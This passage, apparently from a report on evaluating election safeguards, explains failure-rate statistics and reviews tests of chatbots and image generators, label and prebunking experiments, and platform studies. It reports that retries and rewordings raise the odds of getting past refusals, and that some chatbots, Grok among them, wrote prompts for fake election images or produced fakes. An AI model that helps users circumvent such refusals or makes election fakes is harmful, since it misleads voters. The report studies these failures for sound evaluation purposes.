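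(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which gives p = 4.9%

A tool that passes all 60 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 5%. At 95% confidence, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such trials, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Small failure rates matter because users can try again. If a safeguard fails on 5% of tries, the chance that it fails at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

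| Failure rate per try | Average number of tries until the tool fails | Chance that it fails within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | almost 100% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |

Cutting the failure rate from 50% to 5% would stop most people who try once. But a determined person would need 20 tries on average instead of two, which might take a few more minutes.

These figures assume that each try is independent. If a tool always fails on one wording in 20 and never on the others, repeating a single request doesn't help, but trying 20 different wordings still gives a 64% chance of at least one failure. Testers can tell which pattern applies by repeating each of many requests several times. A company might also ban a user after a few refused requests, and a test that spreads its requests over many accounts would miss that.

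Comparing two rounds of tests takes more trials than most testers run. They would need about 350 trials in each round to detect a drop in the failure rate from 40% to 30%.

### The Brennan Center's 2026 tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six popular chatbots on false claims about elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens. The testers posed as people who sympathised with these theories. Every chatbot disputed every claim, even when pressed repeatedly. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's co-authors, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that this was a surprise because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

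The details were less reliable, as half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly said that one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, which a chatbot's developer could not have prevented.

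ISD's test supports the main finding. Its researchers asked each model 50 leading questions in English, and no model affirmed the false claim more than twice (4%). With so few questions, the true rate for a model that did so twice could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. ISD also used an AI model to score the answers, and a manual check of a 5% sample found the scoring between 92% and 100% accurate, so the scoring error could be as large as the rate being measured. Together, the two tests are good evidence that these chatbots seldom endorse familiar election conspiracies, but they can't establish a precise rate.

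Requests for fake evidence produced worse results. The testers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts that would generate fake material in any image tool. Most refused, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote them. Every image tool they then used made at least some convincing fakes, including images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fictional raid on a voter registration drive. This shows that all the tools' safeguards can fail, but comparing the tools, or estimating how many tries a user would need, requires a failure rate for each one.

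The testers also showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August, requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that two months later, most chatbots were not looking for this data. Norden said Gemini was an exception because it had begun to read the data and to indicate when it was inconclusive.

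Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, used Google's own tools to generate a picture of Donald Trump and Ken Paxton with the McDonald's mascot Grimace, then showed it to Gemini. Gemini identified Grimace as an addition but classified the rest as a real photograph. Google's new detection site can recognise AI images only if they were made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao.

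Detection tests also need real images to measure false alarms, which can distort prevalence estimates. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, found that five detection tools together labelled 13.33% of authentic images as AI-generated, and that one tool mislabelled 40% of them.

### The October retest

The Brennan Center repeated its image requests in October, weeks before the midterms. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that, of the companies behind the six image generators, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. ChatGPT now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed the gap between ChatGPT's fast and slow versions. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive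 order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

The evidence for ChatGPT's change is stronger than the evidence for Meta AI's, because ChatGPT changed across a whole group of requests. A tool that randomly refuses a particular request half the time would have a one-in-four chance of refusing it in April and complying in October, even if its developer had changed nothing.

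The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study in August, and Norden said those it had heard from were receptive. That doesn't show the study caused OpenAI's improvement. OpenAI might have made the same changes anyway because of the approaching midterms or as part of a routine update.

The improvement may also have been narrow. Five days after Ahmed's article on the retest, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator had made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This result and the Brennan Center's are compatible if OpenAI had tightened its handling of election fraud but not of candidates, or if the two groups tested different versions.

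### How the scoring rule changes the result

ISD also asked each model 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. The study's total of 2,400 responses includes answers to the leading questions described above. Of the practical answers, 71% in English and 55% in Spanish were accurate and complete. Meta's model twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November instead of 3 November. ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the error rate is probably higher than it would be nationwide.

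OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time, and Gemini did so 84% of the time. With 150 answers each, chance could explain that gap, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Meta's model, which scored 61%.

The definition of failure can affect results more than the choice of tool. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a range of news topics. The headline figure was that 90% of the election answers failed, but the grading covered bias and choice of sources as well as accuracy.

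| Test | Failures under a broad rule | Failures under a narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, described by Bloomberg | 90%: inaccurate, biased or badly sourced | 36%: at least one factual error |
| Brennan Center, described by Hendrix | 50%: an inaccuracy or a bad citation | 33%: a factual error |
| ISD, in de la Fuente and colleagues | 29%: incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12%: outdated or inaccurate |

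An answer that omits a deadline may harm a voter as much as one that gets it wrong, so ISD's broad rule is reasonable. But comparing one test's broad rate with another's narrow rate could make it seem that chatbots had improved or gotten worse when only the rule had changed.

Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI tools about 63 battleground races. With that many answers, chance should move an overall rate by only a fraction of a percentage point, but a poor scoring rule or an unusual set of questions would bias the rate as much as in a small test.

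### Foreign propaganda, and what people would otherwise have read

In a test published in August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true. Scorers counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the correct conclusion. If an answer did only some of these, they called it muddled and counted it as a failure.

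NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time on average. Meta AI's answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers in France shows why the "muddled" category is useful. Meta AI repeated a false story, attributed it to a magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that there was no official confirmation.

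NPR also checked what people would have found without a chatbot. It ran the same questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. For chatbots, this stricter test counted a failure only when they did not challenge the claim at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This comparison is a step towards a counterfactual, because someone who stops using a chatbot will probably use a search engine instead.

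Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone treats the failure rate as the share of all chatbot answers that mislead people, but it matters less for judging how the tools handle propaganda when someone asks about it.

These tests could also miss new claims, which are the hardest cases because chatbots have less to draw on until fact-checkers have examined a claim. Norden expects new election conspiracies to reuse old themes, which would help the chatbots. But a Russia-linked fake video accusing the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas and too late for a test that ended in July. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could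 Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

### Tests from the 2024 campaign

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran an early test of image generators in March 2024. In *Fake Image Factories*, CCDH reported that it gave 40 prompts to each of four tools, which produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The BBC noted in *AI can be easily used to make fake election photos* that all four companies' terms prohibited misleading images. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65% (26 of 40 prompts). With so few prompts, its true rate on similar requests could have been anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

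The companies' responses mostly concerned rules. Stability AI, which owns one of the tools, told CNN that it had updated its policy on 1 March to ban disinformation explicitly and was still putting the change into effect (*Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*). Midjourney pledged to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the election. *Fake Image Factories II*, CCDH's second test, found that Midjourney still made misleading images of the two men in 50% of tests. The fall from 65% in the first test does not measure progress, because the second test concentrated on politicians while the first also covered voting. Even with identical prompts, 40 trials in each round would be enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 30 points.

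Global Witness, another campaign group, applied the same approach to advertising rules. It submitted ads containing false election information to platforms and withdrew them before anyone could see them. In October 2024, TikTok, which bans political advertising, approved four of eight, and Facebook approved one. With only eight ads, chance could explain that difference. The test also stopped at approval, so it could not show whether the platforms would have removed the ads once they were running.

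The later tests don't show steady improvement. Every image tool the Brennan Center tried in 2026 still produced fakes, two years after CCDH's first test. NewsGuard's audits of chatbots found that false answers to news questions rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, according to Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer. NPR and NewsGuard found a lower failure rate in 2026, about a quarter, but they asked different questions.

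### What a failure rate leaves out

An outside test can't show whether anyone besides the testers made similar requests. Midjourney was an exception in 2024 because its users' images were in a public database. According to CCDH (2024), the database contained images that could support election disinformation. Other companies publish refusal totals at most. For example, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for candidates' images in the month before the 2024 election, according to Greene et al. (2025).

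A count of refused requests is more informative alongside the tool's failure rate in testing. If the tool had failed to refuse 5% of requests, 250,000 refusals would imply about 263,000 requests, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If it had failed to refuse 50%, another 250,000 would have succeeded. These estimates assume that users' requests resembled the testers'.

A test also can't show whether people used the output. A fake image may never leave the user's computer, and a wrong answer about a polling date does no harm if the voter checks it. Surveys can show how many people get information from chatbots. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. How many of them received wrong answers depends partly on what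 they asked.

A tool's failure rate can fall a long way without changing the number of fakes that voters see, let alone the outcome of an election, especially if people can make the same fakes with other tools. In August 2024, for example, X launched an image generator with relatively few restrictions (NPR, 2024), so a refusal from another company's tool was easy to get around.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each want a fake image and try up to four AI tools once each, stopping when one complies. If each tool complies with 40% of requests, about 870 people get their image. One company then cuts its tool's rate to 4%, which any outside test would detect. If the other three tools don't change, about 793 people still get their image.

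## Experiments that randomise a mitigation

An outside test shows what an AI tool does, but it doesn't involve voters. To find out whether a mitigation changes what people believe or do, researchers can randomly choose who receives it. They can then use the people who didn't receive it to estimate what the others would have believed and done without the mitigation.

Randomising matters because people who receive a mitigation in the ordinary way tend to differ from people who don't. In New Hampshire, the voters who heard the officials' warning about the robocall were probably those who follow the news. Such people vote more often anyway, so comparing their turnout with everyone else's would have overstated the warning's effect. If officials had instead texted the warning to a random half of the state's registered Democrats, the two halves would have matched, on average, in age, interest in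 politics and every other trait, including those nobody recorded. If turnout had then differed by more than chance could explain, the text would have been the cause.

### Choosing the unit, outcome, duration and holdout

A platform that wants to test AI labels can randomise people, posts or regions. If it randomises people, some users see labels on every AI-made image and others see none. If it randomises posts, some AI-made images are labelled for all users. If it randomises regions, all users in the chosen regions see labels.

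Randomising people is simple and precise, but users talk to each other, so some of the effect can leak to the unlabelled group. Randomising towns keeps most of those conversations within one group. The cost is precision, because people in the same town resemble each other and each extra person adds little new information. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

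where m is the number of people in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 1,000 people in each of 100 towns and a ρ of 0.01, the divisor is about 11. The 100,000 people then provide as much information as about 9,100 people randomised one by one.

The best outcome to measure depends on the mitigation. For a warning about false polling dates, it is turnout, and American voting records show whether each person voted. For a label, it is usually belief, which requires a survey. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with an AI model faded within months, so a belief recorded five minutes after someone sees a label is weak evidence of what they will believe on polling day.

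The holdout can be much smaller than the group that receives the mitigation. When nearly everyone receives it, the holdout needs roughly 1.96/d² people to detect a shift of d in a vote share near half, which is half as many as each of two equal groups would need. That means 19,600 people for a shift of one percentage point and 1.96 million for a tenth of a point. If a platform had 20 million users in a country, a 1% holdout would contain 200,000 people, enough to detect a shift of about 0.3 points, provided the platform could learn how all of them voted.

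### People who noticed the label

Platforms can put a label on a post, but they can't make anyone look at it. In an invented test, a platform shows a false AI-made image to two random groups and labels it for one of them. Average belief in the claim is 52 on a 100-point scale in the unlabelled group and 50.8 in the labelled group, a fall of 1.2 points. Only 30% of the labelled group noticed the label. If the label affects only people who notice it, their belief must have fallen by

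1.2 / 0.30 = 4 points

The platform's label had an effect of 1.2 points overall and 4 points on people who noticed it. The larger figure gives a rough idea of what a more prominent label might do.

Comparing people who noticed the label with people who didn't would give the wrong estimate of its effect. Suppose users who notice labels are more sceptical to begin with and would have averaged 45 without one, while the others would have averaged 55. The label lowers the first group's average to 41 and doesn't change the second's. The two groups then differ by 14 points, but the label caused only 4 of them.

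Dividing by 0.30 also gives the wrong answer if the label influences people who don't remember seeing it. If it lowered their belief by 0.3 points, the effect on those who noticed it would be 3.3 points instead of 4. Memory is also an unreliable way to tell who noticed. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-made image. Readers were bad at recalling afterwards which kind of picture they had seen, and many believed the real photograph was AI-made.

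### What labels do to belief and persuasion

Labels on misleading images reduce belief in the images' claims. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans a social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One image seemed to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The researchers randomised whether the post had a label and the label's wording. They gave people unrelated tasks to distract them from the post before asking about the claim.

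Across all labels, belief fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) In the first experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as one saying that it was manipulated. The AI-generated label, which most resembles the labels that several large platforms use, had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. Some respondents said they had missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post.

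Those experiments used only misleading images, so they can't show how labels affect accurate posts. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested true and false headlines, some written by people and some by AI, on 4,976 participants in the US and Britain. In the first of two experiments, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for a label saying "false". The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, because people assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text, the label had no significant effect.

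A good label would help people tell true claims from false ones, which is a harder test than lowering belief in false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested labels in an experiment with 1,354 people, using a mix of true and false claims with real and AI-made images. Labels raised the share of correct judgements about false claims with AI-made images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people more likely to reject true claims with AI-made images and to accept false claims with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who didn't.

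Labels seem to do even less against persuasive text. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Isabel Gallegos and others at Stanford gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments shifted readers' views by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points, and the interval ran from 1.7 points weaker to 2.0 points stronger. This rules out the label removing more than about 18% of the average shift. A label that did not call the model an expert might have worked better.

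Gallegos and her co-authors repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved the label. The AI-labelled argument did 1.8 points worse than the one credited to a human, a difference close to statistical significance. But people who believe the label may differ from people who don't, so dropping the doubters weakens the protection that random assignment gave against bias. The comparison that keeps everyone in their assigned group is safer. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

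These two lines of research are compatible. A fake photograph is presented as evidence that something happened, so learning that AI made it removes that evidence, whereas an argument can be just as convincing whoever wrote it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys in which people are paid to rate posts. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform, with four kinds of AI label and a control group. A trial on a working platform can show whether a label changes people's behaviour when other things compete for their attention.

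### When unlabelled posts seem truer

A label can also change how people see posts without one. If some images carry a warning, readers may assume that somebody has checked the others. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of which contained AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six images had a label. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations. People in these two groups also perceived the unlabelled images as more authentic than people who saw no labels did, by about a fifth of that amount.

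The size of this spillover affects whether partial labelling helps at all. Let s be the share of AI-made images that a platform manages to label. If the German results held on a real platform, the average change in how authentic its AI-made images seem would be

−0.27 × s + 0.054 × (1 − s)

The average effect on how authentic AI-made images look is zero when s, the share of them that is labelled, is one in six. Labelling a smaller share would make AI-made images look more authentic on average. The real threshold could be higher or lower, because people may draw stronger conclusions from a missing label when labels are common.

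Indicator's *ai labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit in which a reporter made more than 200 AI images and videos and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms did so inconsistently. AI labels also never apply to false claims that use real photographs. These cheap fakes were much more common than AI-made ones in the 2024 US election, so a small rise in belief in them could cancel out a larger fall in belief in AI fakes.

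The evidence for the spillover is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, reports that labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works*, which tested political images, found only limited evidence of this, and Altay and Gilardi found no significant spillover between headlines. The spillover may be stronger for pictures than for text.

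Evaluators have to consider the spillover when they choose what to randomise. If a platform labels half of the AI-made images in each person's feed and compares them with the other half, it will overestimate the effect of the labels, because they also make the unlabelled images seem more authentic. With the German figures, it would measure an effect of 0.32 standard deviations instead of 0.27. Using a separate group that sees no labels as the comparison avoids the problem.

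### Warnings before a rumour arrives

Election officials can also warn people about a false claim before it reaches them, which psychologists call prebunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested this on 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, using warnings written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They assigned each person to one of two topics, voting by noncitizens or errors in voter rolls. Some people received a warning about the rumours on that topic, as an article or through a chatbot. The others received AI-written material on a neutral subject, such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours.

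People who had received the warning agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 10. About a week later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points among the 4,385 participants who were questioned again. These effects were small compared with the initial gap between Republicans and Democrats, which was about 4.5 points, with Republicans more inclined to believe the rumours.

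The warnings also reduced belief in the rumours on the other topic, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 a week later. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as broader resistance to election rumours. The effect may look larger than the one on the assigned topic because people had just read articles promoting the assigned rumours, which would have offset part of the warning's effect.

The warnings had less effect on trust in the election. They raised confidence that the national count would be accurate by 0.16 points, but after the election the difference was half as large and could have been due to chance. By then Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen by far more than any warning had changed it. Without a comparison group surveyed at the same time, a researcher could easily have attributed that rise to the warnings.

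The main estimates include people who barely looked at the material. When the researchers left out those who had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages or spent under five seconds on the article pages, the effects were stronger. This would be expected if the warnings work mainly on people who read them, but engaged readers may also be easier to persuade. Nine in ten participants had the chatbot, so the experiment could not detect a small difference in effectiveness between it and an article, which is cheaper to provide.

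### The Meta experiments of 2020

Meta and outside academics partnered to run some of the largest randomised experiments on social media, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this kind of partnership, the platform's staff make the changes and the academics help to design the study and analyse the data. Users agreed to take part, and the accounts to be changed were chosen at random.

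| Change to the account | Participants, including the comparison group | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in order of time instead of the usual ranking | More than 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Three months | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | No measurable change on eight attitude measures |
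| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Six weeks | Close to zero for polarisation, the election's perceived legitimacy and turnout |
| Political advertisements removed | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | None detectable |

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that putting feeds in time order greatly changed what people saw but did not detectably change their opinions. People with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. In a companion experiment, Guess and his colleagues removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but they were no less polarised.

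In the deactivation study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid one group to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and a comparison group to stay off for only one week. Staying off either platform for the longer period reduced political participation, mostly online. Staying off Facebook may also have lowered Trump's net vote among participants, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

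Of the four changes, removing political advertisements is the closest to a mitigation that platforms now use, since some ban them. The results make it hard to argue that a modest change to what people see for a few weeks will change many votes. But the 2020 election was a presidential race between two very well-known candidates, and voters might be easier to sway in a local contest. The experiments also changed the accounts of only a few thousand people and left the rest of the platform as it was.

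### The dispute over the feed study

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticises the feed study's comparison group. After the November election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. The experiment ran from late September to late December, so for much of it the comparison group's feed contained less misinformation than Facebook's normal feed.

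Suppose the normal ranking puts 10 untrustworthy posts into every 1,000 that a user sees, the emergency ranking puts in 5, and a feed in time order puts in 8. An experiment that switched users to time order would raise the number from 5 to 8 during the emergency, but lower it from 10 to 8 in an ordinary month. Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told his university, UCD in Dublin, that the original paper gave the impression that Facebook's standard algorithm was good at stopping misinformation, which he considered questionable.

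Science published the critique with an editorial and a letter of reply from Guess and his colleagues. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

The random assignment is still valid despite this objection. Both groups were compared over the same weeks, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the time-ordered feed's effect relative to the ranking Facebook was using at the time. It would be wrong to apply that estimate to Facebook's usual ranking. The consequences for attitudes are less clear, because the two groups' feeds would have differed in another way under the usual ranking.

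Bagchi and colleagues also pointed to a conflict of interest that could affect any such partnership. Researchers usually register their plans in advance, so a company can know what they will measure. It does not have to announce changes to its algorithm, so it could make changes that improve its results while the study is running. The critics did not claim that Meta had done this. A dated log of every ranking change during an experiment would let outsiders check.

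### What a randomised test can miss

An experiment on individual users can underestimate a mitigation that works by slowing the spread of a fake. Suppose every 100 people who see a fake pass it on to 90 new people, and a label cuts that by a fifth, to 72. A test on a small random group would show that the label reduces sharing by 20%. But if the whole platform used the label, the reduction would compound with each round of sharing. A fake that starts with 1,000 viewers would reach about 3,600 people in total instead of 10,000, a fall of 64%. Randomising whole communities that rarely share with each other could reveal this larger effect. The effect would be close to zero for a label that doesn't change sharing, and responses in Wittenberg's study suggested that the plain AI label doesn't.

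People who run influence operations don't react to a small test the way they would react to a policy. If a platform labels AI-made images for 1% of its users, these operators have no reason to change anything. Once the platform labels the images for everybody, they may crop out watermarks or move elsewhere, and the effect measured in the test may disappear. The test also wouldn't show a deterrent effect, where operators give up because they expect to be caught.

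Experiments cannot show whether a mitigation prevents rare events, because there are too few elections. Suppose that one national election in 50 suffers a serious last-minute fake, and that a mitigation would prevent all of them. To detect this effect reliably, researchers would need almost 400 elections with the mitigation and as many without. The Alan Turing Institute's researchers counted only 112 national elections between January 2023 and May 2024. Experiments can test parts of the response, such as whether people believe a correction within an hour of seeing it, but estimating the chance that the whole response will be needed requires other evidence.

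### Field experiments without the platform's permission

Condom-Tibau and colleagues compare ways to experiment on social media, using warning labels as their example. Several of these methods need no agreement with the social media company. Surveys and imitation platforms give researchers the most control, but participants know they are in a study and see only what the researchers chose. Other designs work on live platforms.

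Researchers can set up their own accounts, publish posts with and without a warning label, and compare the likes, shares and replies. Real users respond in their usual surroundings, often without knowing about the study. However, the platform's algorithm decides who sees each post, so the labelled and unlabelled versions may reach different people, and any difference could reflect the audience instead of the label. If the posts are false, the researchers are also spreading misinformation.

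Researchers can also recruit people to install a browser extension that adds labels to some posts as they load. The extension can randomise labels by person or by post and record what people click. It does not change how the platform ranks posts, and it may stop working whenever the site changes its design. People who install it are probably more interested in politics or technology than most voters, and an extension on a computer misses what they see on their phones.

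The newest option is to run experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky and Mastodon, which let outsiders build some of the parts that a closed company controls itself. On Bluesky, independent developers can run feeds, apps and moderation services, so a research team could offer its own labelling service, recruit volunteers to use it, and randomise which of them see the labels on real posts. Condom-Tibau and colleagues call these open platform field experiments and argue that they combine realism with an independence that other designs on live platforms lack. The main drawback for election research is that users of open platforms are not a cross-section of voters, so an effect on Bluesky may not hold on Facebook.

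Friends of the volunteers may also see or hear about the labelled posts, in both open and closed networks. Researchers cannot use any of these designs to withhold a takedown from a control group, because only the platform can remove an account for some users and leave it visible to others.

### Leaving people exposed before an election

A holdout means that a company knowingly leaves some voters without a protection that it gives to others, and those voters are worse off if the mitigation works. Suppose a warning prevents one person from losing their vote for every 10,000 people who could see it. If the company withheld the warning from 200,000 people, about 20 of them would lose their vote. Spread across the country, those losses would almost never change a result, but the company would have allowed them in order to measure the warning's effect.

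The argument for a holdout is that a company doesn't know in advance whether a mitigation will help. Label experiments have shown that a mitigation can make people doubt true claims and trust unlabelled fakes. Giving it to everyone is therefore also a risk, and without a comparison group the company might repeat the mistake in every later election. This argument is much weaker for content that can directly stop someone from voting, such as a false polling date. Few people would accept leaving that online for an experiment, and a company can remove it for everyone while testing labels on less dangerous posts.

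Consent is difficult too. Participants in the Meta partnership gave consent, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms typically run their own experiments without telling users. Asking for consent makes a study fairer, but it limits the study to volunteers and may make them more wary. Volunteers also cannot consent for friends to whom they forward a fake.

Researchers can often run an experiment without withholding protection from anyone. They can randomly show each person one of two versions of a label, although this reveals only which version works better. They can also keep the ordinary protections for everyone, randomly invite some people to read an extra warning, and estimate the warning's effect on those who accepted, using the same calculation as for people who noticed a label. Where resources are short, a lottery may be the fairest way to share them. If election officials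 can afford to send reminders to only half of a state's voters, they can choose that half at random without depriving anyone of a reminder they were owed, and the other half becomes the comparison group.

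## Comparisons when nothing was randomised

Most election mitigations take effect for everyone at once. A platform bans a network worldwide, an AI developer tightens its refusals for all users, or officials warn a whole state. Without a randomly chosen holdout, evaluators have to compare against something else, such as the weeks before the ban or a platform that did nothing. Each comparison rests on an assumption about what would have happened without the mitigation, which evaluators can only partly test.

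In a hypothetical case, a network of fake accounts posts AI-made videos about an election on two platforms. Platform A bans the network, but copies posted by ordinary users stay up. Platform B takes no action. Over the next 30 days, daily views of the videos fall from 100,000 to 40,000 on A and from 80,000 to 60,000 on B.

### Before and after

The simplest estimate compares views on platform A before and after the ban. Daily views fell by 60,000, so the ban prevented 60,000 views a day if daily views would otherwise have stayed at 100,000. This assumption is usually wrong because interest in political videos rarely holds steady around an election.

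A better version uses the trend as well as the level. Suppose views on A had been falling by 1,000 a day for a month before the ban. If that had continued for another 30 days, views would have reached 70,000, and the ban's effect would be 30,000. Researchers call this an interrupted time series. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the ban and that nothing else changed views at the same time. Researchers can test the forecasting method on earlier months, whose outcomes they already know. But a method that forecasts quiet months well can still give the wrong answer if a news event coincides with the ban.

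After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes how McCabe and colleagues followed more than 500,000 Twitter users from June 2020 to February 2021. The share of posts linking to misinformation had stayed fairly high since the November election and dropped sharply just after the removals. Part of the drop occurred because the removed accounts could no longer post. But their followers also shared less misinformation, and many QAnon supporters who had not lost their accounts left Twitter.

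McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the drop the removals had caused, because the riot, the news coverage and Donald Trump's suspension all happened within days of one another, and other platforms were removing accounts too. The evidence that the removals caused some of the drop is convincing, partly because removing heavy spreaders must remove their posts.

Comparing users across two platforms can help separate the effects of a ban from those of the news around it. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) paired 762 Twitter users with Reddit accounts that had shared politically similar news in 2020. After the bans, posting declined on both sites, so Twitter's action probably did not cause the decline. The news that people shared became more extreme on Twitter but not on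 Reddit, though the Twitter users returned to their earlier level within a few weeks. Buntain and Snegovaya do not call their results causal. The analysis also leaves out people who had stopped using Twitter by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to have stopped.

### Placebo dates

Researchers can check a before-and-after estimate by repeating the analysis as if the mitigation had begun on other dates, called placebo dates, when nothing happened. If the method often finds large "effects" on those dates, a large effect on the real date is weak evidence that the mitigation worked.

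Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, used 19 of them. Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, lets users write corrections to other people's posts and reviews the corrections before displaying them. In May 2025 it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for each eligible correction it approved. The researchers fitted a model to the 90 days before the payments began, allowing for the trend, the day of the week and the tendency of one day to resemble the next. They projected each measure over the following 90 days and compared the projection with what happened.

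To test the model, they repeated the whole analysis on 19 Wednesdays between January 2024 and January 2025, spaced three weeks apart. Each had 90 days of data on either side, all from before the payments began.

| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without payments | Placebo dates with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | 0 of 19 |
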